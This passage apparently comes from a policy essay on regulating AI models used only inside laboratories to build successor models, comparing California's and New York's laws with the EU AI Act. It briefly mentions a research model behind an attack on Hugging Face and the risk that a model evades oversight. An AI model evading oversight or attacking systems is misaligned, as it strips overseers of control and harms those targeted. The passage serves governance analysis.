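A state can impose duties that a company would not choose, but many rules apply only when a company releases a product. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these rules do not cover the risks of automated AI research, because laboratories use new models internally before the public can. For example, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale.

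Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January, uses it until June to build a better one, and then retires it without releasing it. A law that requires safety tests at release never applies to the first model. It applies to the second, but by then the first model has written much of the second's training data and code.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers both the release of models and their internal use. Developers must publish a report on a new model when they make it available to others. The largest developers must also explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of those risks. The Act therefore applies even to an AI system used only inside a company to build other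 AI. It requires the company to describe the risks but doesn't set a level of risk at which it must stop. New York used California's law as a model for its own RAISE Act.

The European Union's AI Act focuses more on release. Its duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. However, a company that intends to sell one of the most capable models must also assess risks that arise during development. The Act's preamble excludes models that stay inside the company and are used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that builds products is essential to providing them. The Act also requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can understand them, but its list of high-risk uses covers areas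 such as hiring and credit, not AI research.

A law could instead apply from the moment a developer first lets a new model write training data, review code or approve updates for another model. Outsiders cannot see when this happens, so the law would have to require developers to report it, give inspectors the right to check, and protect employees who reveal that their employer failed to report.
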